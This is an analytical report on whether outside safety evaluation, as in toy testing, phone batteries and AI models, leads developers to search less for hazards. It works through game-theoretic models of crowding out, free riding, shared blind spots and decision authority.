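# Does Outside Risk Evaluation Weaken a Developer's Own Search for Hazards?

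## What is delegated, and what the developer might stop doing

In outside risk evaluation, somebody other than the firm that makes a product checks it for dangers. Laboratories do this for toys and phone batteries, and research groups and government institutes now do it for AI models. Their job is to find dangers that the maker has missed or would rather not mention. But the maker usually looks for dangers too, and an outside check may change how hard it looks. It may relax because somebody else is checking, or it may check more carefully for fear of what the outsider will find. Economists study such choices with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, and with the economics of information, which studies how people weigh the effort and expense of finding something out against the benefits.

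Suppose a toy maker has always tested its toys for lead in its own laboratory. In 2008, after a wave of recalls of contaminated toys, the US Congress required children's products to pass tests at an accredited independent laboratory before going on sale. In-house results no longer count towards the certificate the firm needs, so it hires an outside laboratory, and its managers have to decide what to do with their own.

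The law also requires fresh outside tests for as long as production continues, but a firm can have them less often if it also tests its own production. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Periodic Testing* explains that a firm must normally return to the outside laboratory at least once a year. It can wait two years if it follows a written plan for testing its own production, and three if it tests in its own laboratory accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for laboratory competence. In an invented example, a firm makes 50 toys and a round of outside tests costs $3,000 a toy. Outside testing costs $150,000 a year if done yearly and an average of $50,000 a year if done every third year, so keeping the accredited laboratory saves $100,000 a year in fees. If the laboratory costs $250,000 a year to run, the managers must decide whether the faults it finds are worth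 the other $150,000, which depends partly on what the outside laboratory would find anyway.

The toy maker is a developer, the firm that makes the product and could search it for hazards. A hazard is an unidentified property of the product that can cause harm. The outside laboratory is an evaluator, a private or public party outside the developer that tests the product or reviews the developer's tests. Search effort is how much either of them puts into looking for hazards. It is often convenient to express this as the chance of finding a hazard that exists, so a testing programme that would catch six hazards in ten has a search effort of 0.6. Evaluation is delegated when an evaluator does some or all of the searching.

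Inside and outside testing can be hard to tell apart. In 2009 the Los Angeles Times reported, in *Third-party safety tests not required for Mattel*, that CPSC had let the largest US toy maker use its own laboratories for tests that a new law required outsiders to do. CPSC lists such laboratories as "firewalled" third parties, meaning that the owner has shown it cannot influence the results. Mattel said that having staff a few feet from the production lines let it test more than any other toy company. A critic found it ironic that a company responsible for six of the recalls that led to the law got this treatment. Mattel owns these laboratories, so for the question of how hard developers search for hazards, their work counts as the developer's own.

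### Why anyone wants an evaluator

The developer wants to sell the product, which is the plainest reason to have someone else test it. This conflict of interest makes the developer's tests less trustworthy but not worthless, so *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), an argument for outside evaluation of AI models, seems to go too far in calling self-evaluation structurally incapable of ensuring safety. The best-known cautionary example is also less clear than it looks. Samsung withdrew its Galaxy Note 7 phone in 2016 because the batteries caught fire. TIME reported that October that Samsung was the only manufacturer to certify batteries in its own laboratory under the scheme run by CTIA, the American wireless trade group. Yet Samsung had done so since 2009 without a failure on this scale, according to SamMobile (2016), and its tests of the Note 7 battery had shown nothing wrong. An outside laboratory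 running the same tests might also have passed the battery.

Evaluators also know things that developers do not. People who built a product share training and habits, and they tend to test for the failures they can imagine. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point to the large number of outsiders willing to look for risks in AI models and to their range of backgrounds. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add that cohesive teams talk themselves out of their doubts and that outsiders are less prone to do so.

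Outside evaluation can also make safety claims more credible. A buyer who cannot inspect a product has little reason to believe the seller's claim that it is safe, and more reason to believe an outside evaluator's. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists validating developers' claims and supporting purchasing decisions among the uses of third-party testing. An evaluator can be useful in this way even if it finds no hazards that the developer missed.

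The developer's own search is still necessary. CPSC's *Testing and Labeling Pertaining to Product Certification* (2011), the rule that put the toy law into practice, left the number of test samples to the manufacturer or importer, on the ground that this party typically knows more than others about the product and how it is made. The agency's guidance gives the example of a manufacturer that casts parts in a metal die and knows to test more often as the die wears down. A laboratory that receives samples in the post has no way of knowing how old the die was. If the developer stops looking for hazards, the evaluator may be unable to make up for it, even with a generous budget.

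### Four arrangements

The term "outside testing" covers at least four arrangements, which leave the developer in quite different positions.

The evaluator may replace in-house testing. Microsoft and Lenovo both once ran battery certification laboratories, but by October 2016 CTIA had said that both were closing, according to SamMobile. A firm can, however, outsource certification and keep the testing that informs its engineers. Motorola, which Lenovo owned, told reporters that it still tested batteries in its own facility before sending them to outside laboratories for certification.

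The evaluator may instead test in parallel, with both parties examining the same product separately. After the recall, Samsung put 700 engineers to work on more than 200,000 phones and 30,000 batteries, according to its *Our safety promise*, while three outside firms, UL, Exponent and TÜV Rheinland, ran their own investigations. The developer can most easily neglect its own testing under this arrangement, because the evaluator can go ahead even when the developer has done very little.

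In a review, the evaluator mostly examines the developer's evidence and judges whether it supports the developer's conclusion, rather than testing the product itself. Brundage and colleagues cite METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, which reviewed a risk report that the AI company Anthropic had written about its own model. A developer can't leave the whole search for hazards to the reviewer, because it would then have no evidence to submit, but it could limit its search to the places it expects the reviewer to look.

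Finally, the evaluator may decide on release, a power that can be added to any of the other arrangements. The toy maker signs its own certificate, but it cannot sign without a passing result from the outside laboratory, so a failed test keeps the toy off the shelves. This power changes what the developer stands to lose when the evaluator finds something, and it takes a decision away from the developer. An evaluator without it can only share its findings and embarrass the developer.

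Real schemes combine these arrangements. Under the toy rule, outside testing replaces in-house testing for certification, and the outside result acts as a veto. CPSC also describes the repeated outside tests as a check on whether the manufacturer's internal processes work, which is close to review.

### Searching, reporting and repairing

Suppose the toy maker's safety record gets worse after the outside laboratory arrives. The toy maker may have searched less for hazards, searched as much as before but kept quiet about what it found, or found a hazard and reported it as required but delayed the repair. The worry that evaluators make developers lazy is about searching, so evidence of silence or slow repairs does not bear on it directly.

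The tobacco industry shows that a company can search for hazards and still misreport what it finds. As Bommasani and colleagues recount, tobacco companies ran research that confirmed the harm of smoking while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. More searching would not have fixed this failure, which calls for disclosure rules and independent verification.

Fixing one of these failures can worsen another. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) models firms that can pay to learn about the risks of their products. When the law forces firms to disclose what they learn, customers benefit more from what the firms know, but the firms choose to learn less because they can no longer stay silent about bad news. A count of disclosed hazards alone could easily mislead, because it wouldn't show that firms were searching less.

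Repair depends more obviously on search. Under the toy rule, if one sample fails its certification test, the manufacturer must investigate why and address the cause before certifying the toy, even if every other sample passed. In 2016, Samsung began replacing phones before anyone had established why they burned, and it had to withdraw the replacements too.

### What a finding is worth, and to whom

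A careful and honest developer can still search too little, because finding a hazard is worth less to the firm than to everyone combined. Suppose the toy has a one-in-ten chance of containing a hazard. Selling it with the hazard would cause $1,000,000 in total losses, including $300,000 to the firm in recall costs and compensation. A redesign before sale would cost $50,000, and a test certain to reveal the hazard would cost $40,000.

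One time in ten, the test replaces a $1,000,000 loss to society with a $50,000 repair, so its average value to society is 0.1 × $950,000 = $95,000, more than twice its $40,000 price. In the same case, the firm avoids a loss of only $300,000 and pays for the $50,000 repair, so the test's average value to the firm is 0.1 × $250,000 = $25,000. That is less than the test's price, so the firm does not test.

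Firms can also have too much reason to look for information. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes information that can raise the value of a thing from mere foreknowledge of what it is worth. Suppose the toy maker can spend $40,000 to learn, a little before everyone else, that its toy is better than buyers assume, and can then charge them $60,000 more in total. The firm gains $20,000, but the toy is unchanged, and society has spent $40,000 on moving money from buyers to the seller. In Shavell's model, sellers who are free to choose what they disclose have too much reason to acquire information, judged by its value to society. Knowledge of a hazard is mostly of the first kind, because it allows a repair, so the usual worry is that firms look for hazards too little.

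The private value of $25,000 in the example is based on the assumption that nobody else is looking for hazards. An outside evaluator may make the firm's own test worth less or more to the firm.

### Two opposed predictions

A party's best response is the choice that leaves it best off, given what the other party does. To find the toy maker's best response, one could ask its managers how much testing they would pay for if the outside laboratory caught no hazards, three in ten, or nine in ten. The laboratory's effort is a strategic substitute for the toy maker's if the managers' answers fall as the laboratory gets better, and a strategic complement if the answers rise. The answers may well fall over one range and rise over another. Crowding out occurs when one party actually searches less because the other searches more.

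These words describe incentives and have little to do with whether the two parties run similar tests. The relation can also differ depending on whose effort is responding. Under the toy rule, for example, a developer that tests more needs fewer visits to the outside laboratory, so on the evaluator's side the two efforts are substitutes. But a firm that knows this has a reason to test more. Some manufacturers made this point to CPSC while it was drafting the rule, arguing that official recognition of in-house laboratories would encourage other firms to build them.

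A firm may search less for hazards when an outside laboratory tests its products. If the laboratory is going to find the lead in the paint, the firm gains little by finding it first and can spend the money elsewhere. Testing fees can also reduce a small firm's own search. In CPSC's 2021 *Regulatory Flexibility Act Review of Testing and Labeling Regulations*, the agency's staff concluded that certification through outside testing remained a significant cost for some small businesses. A firm short of money may well cut its own testing to cover that cost.

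The opposite prediction is that outside evaluation makes a developer search harder. A failed outside test can mean a delayed launch, an angry retailer or a public report, and a developer can avoid all of these by finding the hazard first. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI companies which expect an independent review may invest earlier in stronger safeguards. This is rather weak support, because they present it only as a possibility and safeguards are closer to repair than to search. Developers may also learn from outside evaluation. Google reports in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) that its external testers' findings help it identify gaps in its own evaluation methods. A developer that knows about such gaps can search more effectively, and may decide to spend more time searching.

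A single firm could do both, dropping the routine lead test that the outside laboratory repeats and adding a test for a problem that embarrassed it last year. A formal model can weigh the two effects against each other, but it requires an estimate of how much of what the evaluator finds the developer would have found alone, and such figures are scarce. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), a study of a programme that pays outsiders for reporting software flaws, found that the programme attracted top researchers and valuable bug reports. It left open whether the firm's own engineers and tools would have caught the same bugs in their ordinary work.

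## A simple model of two parties looking for the same hazard

The model below, an illustration made for this report, shows when an evaluator makes a developer search less, and when the cutback is large enough to leave more hazards in the product than before. The model leaves out a good deal to keep the algebra simple enough to do by hand, and some of the omissions matter.

Let q be the chance that a toy contains a hazard. The toy maker chooses x, the chance that it finds the hazard if there is one, and pays cx²/2 for the search, where c is larger for firms that find searching more expensive. Because x is squared, each further increase in x costs more than the last. Raising x from 0.4 to 0.8, for example, costs three times as much as raising it from 0 to 0.4. An outside laboratory also searches, and it finds the hazard, if there is one, with probability y. The two searches are independent,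 so a hazard that the toy maker missed is no harder for the laboratory to find than any other.

If nobody finds the hazard, the toy goes on sale and the firm loses D (the loss if missed) through recalls, compensation and lost customers. If only the laboratory finds it, the firm loses F (the loss if caught), perhaps through a delayed launch. If the firm finds it, whether or not the laboratory also does, the firm loses G (the loss from knowing), which includes the cost of a redesign and sometimes legal exposure. Injuries to children count in D only to the extent that the firm pays for them.

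The firm's expected loss, including what it spends on searching, is

q[xG + (1 − x)(yF + (1 − y)D)] + cx²/2.

Raising x by one percentage point costs the firm about 0.01cx. It also saves about 0.01q[(1 − y)D + yF − G], because the firm now pays G in cases where it would otherwise have paid F or D. The firm does best to keep searching until the two amounts are equal, which gives

x = q[(1 − y)D + yF − G]/c.

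Since x is a probability, a result below 0 means the firm does not search, and a result above 1 means it searches until it is certain to find the hazard. Between those limits, the slope of x with respect to y is q(F − D)/c. A better laboratory turns cases that would have cost the firm D into cases that cost it F, so the firm searches less if F is below D and more if F is above D. A higher G reduces the firm's search but does not change the slope.

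### A mediocre evaluator can be worse than none

The toy maker still has a one-in-ten chance of a hazard and still loses $300,000 if it sells one. Let c be $37,500, so that qD/c = 0.8, and for now let F and G both be zero, so that failing the outside test costs nothing and repairs are free. Working alone, the firm spends $12,000 and finds 80% of hazards. If an outside laboratory also tests the toys and finds 30% of hazards, the firm searches less and finds 56%. The chance that both miss a hazard is 0.44 × 0.7 = 0.308, so the share of hazards that reach the shops rises from 20% to about 31%.

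The table repeats the exercise, with G at zero throughout, for better laboratories, for a firm with half as much reason to search, and for a firm that loses as much from being caught as from a recall.

| y | x if qD/c = 0.8 and F = 0 | Both miss | x if qD/c = 0.4 and F = 0 | Both miss | x if qD/c = 0.8 and F = D | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.200 | 0.40 | 0.600 | 0.80 | 0.200 |
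| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.308 | 0.28 | 0.504 | 0.80 | 0.140 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.10 | 0.225 | 0.80 | 0.050 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.092 | 0.04 | 0.096 | 0.80 | 0.020 |

In the first case, the laboratory has to find three quarters of all hazards to make up for the search it displaces. The firm is still better off with the 30% laboratory, because it saves $6,120 on testing while its expected recall costs rise by only $3,240. But in the earlier example a missed hazard cost society $1,000,000 in total, so the extra missed hazards cost society $10,800 on average. That is more than the firm saves on testing, even before counting the laboratory's fee.

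With qD/c = 0.4, outside testing lowers the share of missed hazards at every level of testing. The firm still cuts its search by 30% when a laboratory that finds 30% of hazards is added, but the cut is smaller in absolute terms because the firm was searching less to begin with. If F and G are zero, a small amount of outside testing raises the share of missed hazards only if the firm would have found more than half of all hazards by itself.

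If F equals D, the laboratory does not crowd out the firm's own search, and every hazard it finds that the firm missed adds to safety. A lower F can also prevent a net loss of safety. With qD/c at 0.8, three quarters of D is enough, however many hazards the laboratory finds, although the firm still searches somewhat less than it did alone. If F is only half of D, a laboratory that finds fewer than half of hazards is worse than none. One way to raise F would be to fine the firm for each hazard that it missed and the laboratory found.

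### The careful firm is the one to worry about

Crowding out is therefore the greatest concern where the developer had strong reasons of its own to search, because it expected to bear much of the harm or could search easily. Political science has a similar result. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting 2003) models a political leader who decides how many agencies should handle one task. Extra agencies help less if even one of them already wants roughly what the leader wants, and several can do worse than one because each leaves the work to the others. Ting's agencies also choose policies, which the laboratories in the toy model do not, so the parallel is loose.

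A developer that bears little of the harm may instead search harder when an outside evaluator is also searching. For example, a toy firm has little to fear from a missed hazard if the injuries appear years later, when nobody can trace them to a manufacturer, but it would lose a retailer's order if a toy failed a laboratory test. If qD/c is 0.1 and qF/c is 0.5, the firm finds 10% of hazards alone, 22% when the laboratory finds 30%, and 40% when the laboratory finds 75%. The share that nobody finds falls from 90% to 55% and then to 15%. If the evaluator can also block the sale, F includes the lost sales and the effect may be stronger.

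The same 30% laboratory thus makes the careful firm's toys more dangerous and the careless firm's toys safer. The careful firm's toys are still safer, with 31% of hazards missed compared with 55% at the careless firm, so a regulator that wants to reduce accidents might well accept some crowding out at the careful firm to make the careless firm's toys safer.

### Free riding on a shared search

Economists would recognise the toy maker's behaviour as free riding on a public good, something that benefits everyone whoever provides it. Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that free riding depends on how individual contributions combine. Economists had usually assumed that they add up. Under a weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines how much of the good everyone gets, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Under a best-shot rule, the largest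 contribution does, as when any one person's success secures the prize for everybody. Undersupply is less severe under the weakest-link rule than when contributions add up, and more severe under the best-shot rule. Experiments reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed this.

Looking for a hazard resembles a best-shot problem, in which only the best effort counts, because one find is enough. The resemblance is imperfect because two independent searches find more hazards than the better one alone. The toy maker finds a hazard with probability 0.56 and the laboratory with probability 0.3, so together they find about 69% of hazards.

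In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian analyzes computer systems that several people maintain. Each person benefits if the system works and bears the cost of their own effort. If reliability depends on the sum of their efforts, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, and adding more people with identical benefits and costs doesn't change the total effort. In the weakest-link case, where reliability depends on the lowest effort, each of two people matches the other's effort up to some limit. Review of a developer's evidence is closer to the weakest-link case, because a problem may surface only if the developer collects the right data and the reviewer reads it properly. Careful data collection is wasted if the reviewer skims, so a better reviewer can lead the developer to put in more effort even if F is small.

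The published model closest to the toy maker's is in Cheng (2005), *Redundancy and Reliability*. Team members independently watch a system for errors, and all are penalized if one gets through. Each new member makes the others less watchful, and Cheng derives the condition under which this makes the system less reliable. With the quadratic search cost used here, adding a member lowers reliability when each member is finding more than half of the errors. In Cheng's model with the toy maker's numbers, one checker alone misses 20% of errors. Two checkers who count on each other find 44% each and jointly miss 31%, and at least eight equally diligent checkers are needed to miss fewer errors than one checker alone.

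### How fast the cost of searching rises

The loss of safety in these examples depends on the quadratic cost, which was chosen for convenience. Suppose instead that every round of testing costs the same and catches the same fraction of the remaining hazards, which is Varian's case in which efforts add up. A firm would then keep testing until the remaining danger no longer justified another round, regardless of who had run the earlier ones. If it would miss 20% of hazards when working alone, then 20% are still missed when a laboratory finds 30%, because the firm cuts its own search from 0.8 to 0.71. Outside testing does not change safety until the laboratory finds more than 80% of hazards, by which point the firm has stopped searching.

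Real testing probably gets harder faster than that. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) prove in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* that if some faults are harder to find than others, a second round of the same kind of testing catches a smaller fraction of the remaining faults than the first did, because the easy ones are gone. A firm whose testing gets harder this quickly still cuts back when an independent laboratory starts testing, but not by enough to cancel the benefit. If the laboratory just runs more of the firm's own tests, the firm can drop one round for each round the laboratory runs, and the total stays the same.

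So the jump from 20% to 31% is a possibility to guard against, but a poor forecast. The direction of the firm's response is more robust. As long as the two searches are independent and each further step costs more than the last, a firm with F below D searches less, or the same amount, when the laboratory improves.

A similar point came up in a dispute about nuclear security. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards at nuclear facilities could make them less secure. One reason was that guards may relax when they believe that others will act. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated the argument and found that such shirking wasted part of the extra manpower, but that the fall in security came from the growing chance that one of the guards was working for the terrorists, a problem that shirking then made worse. Bunn, in *Thinking about how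 many guards will do the job*, replied that Sagan's argument is a reason to think carefully about the number of guards, but does not show that adding more would bring no substantial benefit. The same reply applies to evaluators, because the possibility of shirking does not show how much shirking there would be.

### Shared blind spots

The model's least realistic assumption is that the two searches are independent. The toy maker's engineers and the laboratory's staff may have attended the same courses and read the same standards.

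In an extreme case, some hazards are easier to find than others and both parties find them in the same order. A laboratory that catches 30% of hazards then catches only those the firm would find with modest effort. Search is now a true best shot, because the total found depends only on the more thorough search. With qD/c at 0.8 and no loss from being caught, the firm still finds 80% of hazards as long as the laboratory finds fewer than 40%, since the laboratory adds nothing to what the firm finds anyway. Above 40%, the firm stops searching entirely. It would have to pay to find the laboratory's hazards again before finding any new ones, and this search would cost more than the losses it would prevent. A laboratory that finds half of all hazards therefore leaves the other half in the toys, compared with 20% when the firm works alone.

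At the opposite extreme, the laboratory looks for toxic paint and the firm for weak hinges, and neither could find what the other finds. The firm cannot free ride on the laboratory, so it searches as before, and every hazard the laboratory finds would otherwise have reached the shops. An evaluator who works differently from the developer therefore finds more hazards that the developer would have missed, and displaces less of the developer's own search.

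There may also be hazards that neither party would find however long it looked. If a quarter of hazards are like this, testing can't bring the share missed below 25%. The firm also has less to gain from searching, since a quarter of the time the search is bound to fail. Working alone, it would find 60% of the detectable hazards instead of 80%.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* gives some evidence of how much the blind spots of separate groups overlap in practice. Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The programs were very reliable individually, but in a million test cases, two or more failed together 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only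 about 126 such cases. More than one programmer had overlooked the same special case when working out whether three points lie on a straight line. This is only indirect evidence about evaluators, because the students were building a product, not inspecting one. Still, people who make the same mistakes when building may well overlook the same mistakes when inspecting.

Littlewood and colleagues have evidence on inspection itself, from student volunteers who looked for planted faults in two simulated railway-signalling programs. Some read the code and others tested how the program behaved. On one program, the average reader missed 44% of the faults and the average tester missed 49%, so if their misses were independent, both would miss about 22%. They calculated that a reader and a tester together would miss 18%, while two readers would miss 25%. The mixed pair did better than independence predicts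 because faults that were hard for one group were often easy for the other. For example, 15% of readers and 94% of testers missed one particular fault. On the second program, the mixed pair did no better than independence predicts, but it still did better than two readers or two testers. Each program had only eight faults, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

Similar overlaps appear when AI models check other AI models' work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more of the same errors if they share a developer or base architecture, and also if each is accurate. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared the problems that AI reviewers reported. Reports from the same model overlapped by 52%, and those from different models by 37% to 46%. Using a different model as the reviewer therefore reduces duplication but leaves a lot of it.

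### Reputation, cost and more than one hazard

The toy maker cannot observe y, so it bases its search on its estimate of y. Suppose F and G are zero, qD/c is 0.8, and the toy maker thinks the laboratory finds 75% of hazards when the true figure is 30%. It then cuts its search to 0.2, and 56% of hazards get past both parties. If it instead thinks the figure is 30% when it is really 75%, it searches at 0.56, and only 11% get through. An evaluator with an inflated reputation can therefore do more damage than one known to be mediocre. Uncertainty about y alone changes little, because the toy maker's expected loss depends only on its average estimate of y.

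The model also leaves out the cost of the laboratory's search. Varian notes that when the result depends on total effort, the person with the most to gain per dollar does the work, even if someone else could do it more cheaply. This applies to evaluation if an outside laboratory spends weeks on a fault that a production engineer would have spotted in an afternoon. The arrangement could waste money even if no more hazards are missed than before.

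When there are several hazards, searching less for one may free effort for another. Suppose the toy maker looks for lead and for small parts that could choke a child, that each has qD/c = 0.8, and that its staff can manage a total search effort of at most 1. Alone, it puts 0.5 into each and misses half of each. A laboratory then starts testing for lead and finds 75% of it. The firm cuts its lead search to 0.2 and raises its search for small parts to 0.8, and 20% of each hazard now goes unnoticed. Someone who looked only at the firm's lead testing would see severe crowding out, although the firm is searching as much as before and its toys are much safer.

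### Who looks first

The toy maker can examine a design while it is still a drawing, but the laboratory usually sees finished samples. This gives the developer a reason to search, which the model already includes through F and G. If changing the drawing costs $2,000 and changing the tooling after a failed test costs $50,000, G is $2,000 and F is $50,000. With the 30% laboratory, these values raise the careful firm's search from 0.56 to 0.59. The increase is small because $50,000 is still far below the $300,000 that a missed hazard would cost the firm.

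Hazards that only an early search could find pose a greater danger. For these, y is zero, however good the laboratory is at finding other hazards, and a firm that understands this has no reason to search less. But a firm that relies on the laboratory's overall record might cut its early search to 0.2 along with the rest, and then 80% of these hazards would go undetected.

The order of moves has another effect if the evaluator adjusts its effort to the developer's. Varian, in *Sequential Provision of Public Goods*, shows that less of a public good may be supplied if the party that values it most goes first, because that party can do little and rely on the other to step in. Suppose the laboratory has the same search costs as the firm and enough of a stake to find half of all hazards if the firm did nothing. Together they miss 28% of hazards if they choose their efforts at the same time, but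 half if the firm goes first and the laboratory can see the firm's effort, because the firm then does nothing.

People may not follow self-interest as strictly as this model assumes. *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* reports an experiment on Varian's theory in which contributing in sequence did lower the total. But some late contributors punished a stingy first contributor by giving less than was in their own interest, and first contributors gave more than the theory predicts. An evaluator that refuses to make up for a developer's weak search might likewise lead the developer to search harder, if the evaluator is willing to let hazards through.

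The evaluator's liability also affects both parties' effort. Pae and Yoo (2001), in *Strategic interaction in auditing*, model a company's owner who invests in internal financial controls and an auditor who checks the accounts. If the auditor owes investors large damages for mistakes, the auditor works too hard and the owner spends too little on controls. If the damages are small, the auditor does too little and the owner spends too much. In their model, no level of damages gets both to do the right amount.

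## When the evaluator can also overrule the developer

In the toy maker's model, the laboratory's power to block a sale mattered only because it raised the loss if caught. But an evaluator with this power also decides what happens after the developer finds a hazard, which changes what the finding is worth to the developer. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models this problem for a boss and a subordinate. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over what happens. A boss who knows little about a matter may have formal authority but little real authority, because she does better to approve the subordinate's proposal than to risk choosing something worse herself.

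### The model

A principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) can carry out one project or none. They have at least three candidates, which look alike at first, and some are so bad that neither party would pick a project blindly. If the principal's favourite goes ahead, she gets B and the agent gets βb on average. If the agent's favourite goes ahead, he gets b and the principal gets αB. α and β, which lie between 0 and 1, measure congruence, or how well each party does when the other gets its way. The agent earns a fixed wage, so he cares only about which project they choose.

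The principal and the agent can both investigate. With probability E, the principal learns what every project is worth, and otherwise it learns nothing. The same is true of the agent with probability e. Their efforts cost them gP(E) and gA(e), which rise at an increasing rate, like the toy maker's search cost.

Suppose first that the principal decides. If she is informed, she picks her favourite. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it. Their expected payoffs are

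uP = EB + (1 − E)eαB − gP(E) and uA = Eβb + (1 − E)eb − gA(e).

With g′ standing for the cost of a little more effort, the same reasoning as for the toy maker gives

(1 − αe)B = g′P(E) and (1 − E)b = g′A(e).

The agent's equation shows why he searches less as the principal learns more. His knowledge affects the outcome only when she is uninformed, which happens with probability 1 − E. When she is informed, she picks the option she prefers, whatever he has found.

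If the agent decides instead, he picks his favourite whenever he is informed, and takes the principal's suggestion only when he is not. The equations become

(1 − e)B = g′P(E) and (1 − βE)b = g′A(e).

Even when the principal knows everything, the agent now gains (1 − β)b by being informed too, because he can choose his preferred project instead of hers. He therefore searches more than he did when she could overrule him. She searches less, since her knowledge now matters only when he has none. She also loses control by giving him the decision, because he will sometimes choose a project that she would have rejected.

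For example, suppose α = β = 0.5, B = 100 and b = 80, and searching costs the principal 100E² and the agent 50e².

| | Principal decides | Agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| Principal's effort, E | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Agent's effort, e | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Chance that at least one is informed | 69% | 78% |
| Principal's expected payoff | 39.1 | 39.1 |
| Agent's expected payoff | 27.5 | 33.1 |

With these numbers, the principal does equally well whether she keeps the decision or lets the agent decide, because the agent's extra effort offsets her loss of control. She does better to let the agent decide if α is 0.6 (46.6 against 43.3), and to keep the decision if α is 0.4 (35.4 against 31.6).

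A principal who keeps the right to decide may lose little by being bad at investigating. If searching is twice as hard for her, her effort falls to 0.17 and the agent's rises to 0.67. Her payoff falls only from 39.1 to 38.9, and the chance that at least one of them is informed rises to 72%. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm should give its managers somewhat more subordinates than they can comfortably supervise. A manager's promise not to interfere is hard to believe, but an overloaded manager doesn't have time to interfere.

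### Known rules and unknown hazards

Aghion and Tirole accept that checking often improves behaviour. In what they call monitoring models, both sides know beforehand what counts as wrong, such as cheating on taxes or embezzling from an employer. More checking makes wrongdoing more likely to be discovered, so people behave better. In their own model, nobody knows beforehand which project is right, and the principal's investigation makes the agent's work less likely to affect the result.

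Testing toys for lead is an example of monitoring. The firm knows the legal limit, and more frequent tests make a contaminated batch more likely to cost it money. A hazard that nobody has thought of is closer to Aghion and Tirole's case. If the laboratory finds it, the firm's own search was unnecessary. The discovery also does not show that the firm was careless, because diligent searchers miss things too.

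The division is only approximate. In the toy maker's model, a firm that loses more from being caught than from a recall searches harder when the laboratory improves, even for hazards that no rule covers. So checking works as monitoring because missing the hazard brings a loss, and a written rule mostly makes that loss easier to justify and impose. A regulator can also make part of the search a known requirement by specifying the number of samples or the tests to run, although a firm can follow such a plan exactly and learn little from it.

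### A developer is looking for bad news

If the model is applied to outside evaluation, the principal would be an evaluator that can block a sale, and the agent would be the developer. The projects would be selling the product as it is, redesigning it or dropping it. A high β would then mean that the developer does fairly well even when the evaluator's preferred option is chosen.

The comparison with Aghion and Tirole's agent fails in one important respect, because the agent is looking for a project he will like, and nothing happens until somebody finds one. A developer already has a product it likes and is looking for reasons not to sell it. If it learns nothing and has the final say, it sells the product. The agent works harder when he has the final say, but that result depends on his having nothing worth doing until he investigates.

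A footnote in the same article describes a situation closer to the developer's. It adds a project that the agent already knows will give him a benefit bA and harm the principal. If he has the power to decide and learns nothing, he chooses that project, so investigating gains him only b − bA. He therefore searches less when he has the power to decide. In the worked case, with bA at 48, his effort is 0.32 if he decides and 0.5 if the principal does. Selling an untested toy is this kind of project for a firm that expects to escape most of the harm.

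Aghion and Tirole answer that a sensible contract would forbid the harmful project or let the principal veto it, and the agent would then again search more when he has the right to decide. This suggests that an evaluator could block untested products and leave other choices to the developer. Another of their footnotes explains that if the agent can prove what he knows, an uninformed principal can refuse to approve anything until he shows her evidence that rules out the harmful project. An evaluator that lacks the means to search for hazards itself could do the same, and the developer would have to search for them before it could sell its product.

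A veto can also make the developer less forthcoming. Suppose the agent knows something at the outset that would make the principal's investigation easier. If she has the final decision, he gains from telling her only if β is greater than e, meaning her favourite project is worth more to him than his chance of getting his own way while she is uninformed. In the worked case the two are equal, so he would withhold the information if β were any lower. An agent who cannot be overruled does not have this reason to withhold it. A developer might likewise withhold design records from an evaluator that can stop the launch, even if it would have shared them with one that could only advise.

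A veto can cover only some decisions. Aghion and Tirole consider a principal who lets the agent go ahead but can reverse his choice at a cost, and so reverses it only when the stakes are high. The agent searches more than he would if he needed approval every time, but less than he would if he were entirely free. Regulators that investigate after release have this kind of power.

Shared aims do not solve the problem either. Carbonara (1999), in *The Optimal Allocation of Power in Organizations*, notes that an agent whose interests are very close to the principal's may leave the investigating to her even if he has the final say, since he will be happy with whatever she finds. The equation for an agent who decides shows the same tendency, with his effort in the worked case falling from 0.75 to 0.67 as β rises from 0.5 to 1. So a developer that cares about safety as much as its evaluator does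 could still be tempted to rely on the evaluator's work.

### Oversight that makes effort worthwhile

In *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration* (Orzach and Quist, 2024), an employee looks for an idea. If he finds one, his boss investigates what it would be worth to each of them and can then reject it. The paper opens with the example of Steve Jobs, who once asked Apple's designers for 50 versions of a cardboard box. The designers often said his interventions motivated them.

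Suppose a toy designer has ten designs. Six would earn him and his boss $10,000 each, three would lose each of them $10,000, and one would earn him $10,000 at her expense. If the boss approves every design without reviewing it, a design is worth $4,000 to him on average. If she reviews them all and approves only the six good ones, the average rises to $6,000, because she rejects three designs that would have lost him money, and he has more reason to work. Now suppose that only one design is bad for both and three are good for the designer alone. A design is then worth $8,000 to him without review and still $6,000 with it, so her review gives him less reason to work. In general, a better-informed boss motivates an employee if the ideas she rejects would, on average, have lost him money.

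The employee in this model does not search for hazards, so the model applies only indirectly to a developer's search. It does suggest that an evaluator encourages effort when it supplies something the developer's work lacks. A firm whose tests produce odd results may look for more of them if an outside laboratory can tell it which ones are dangerous.

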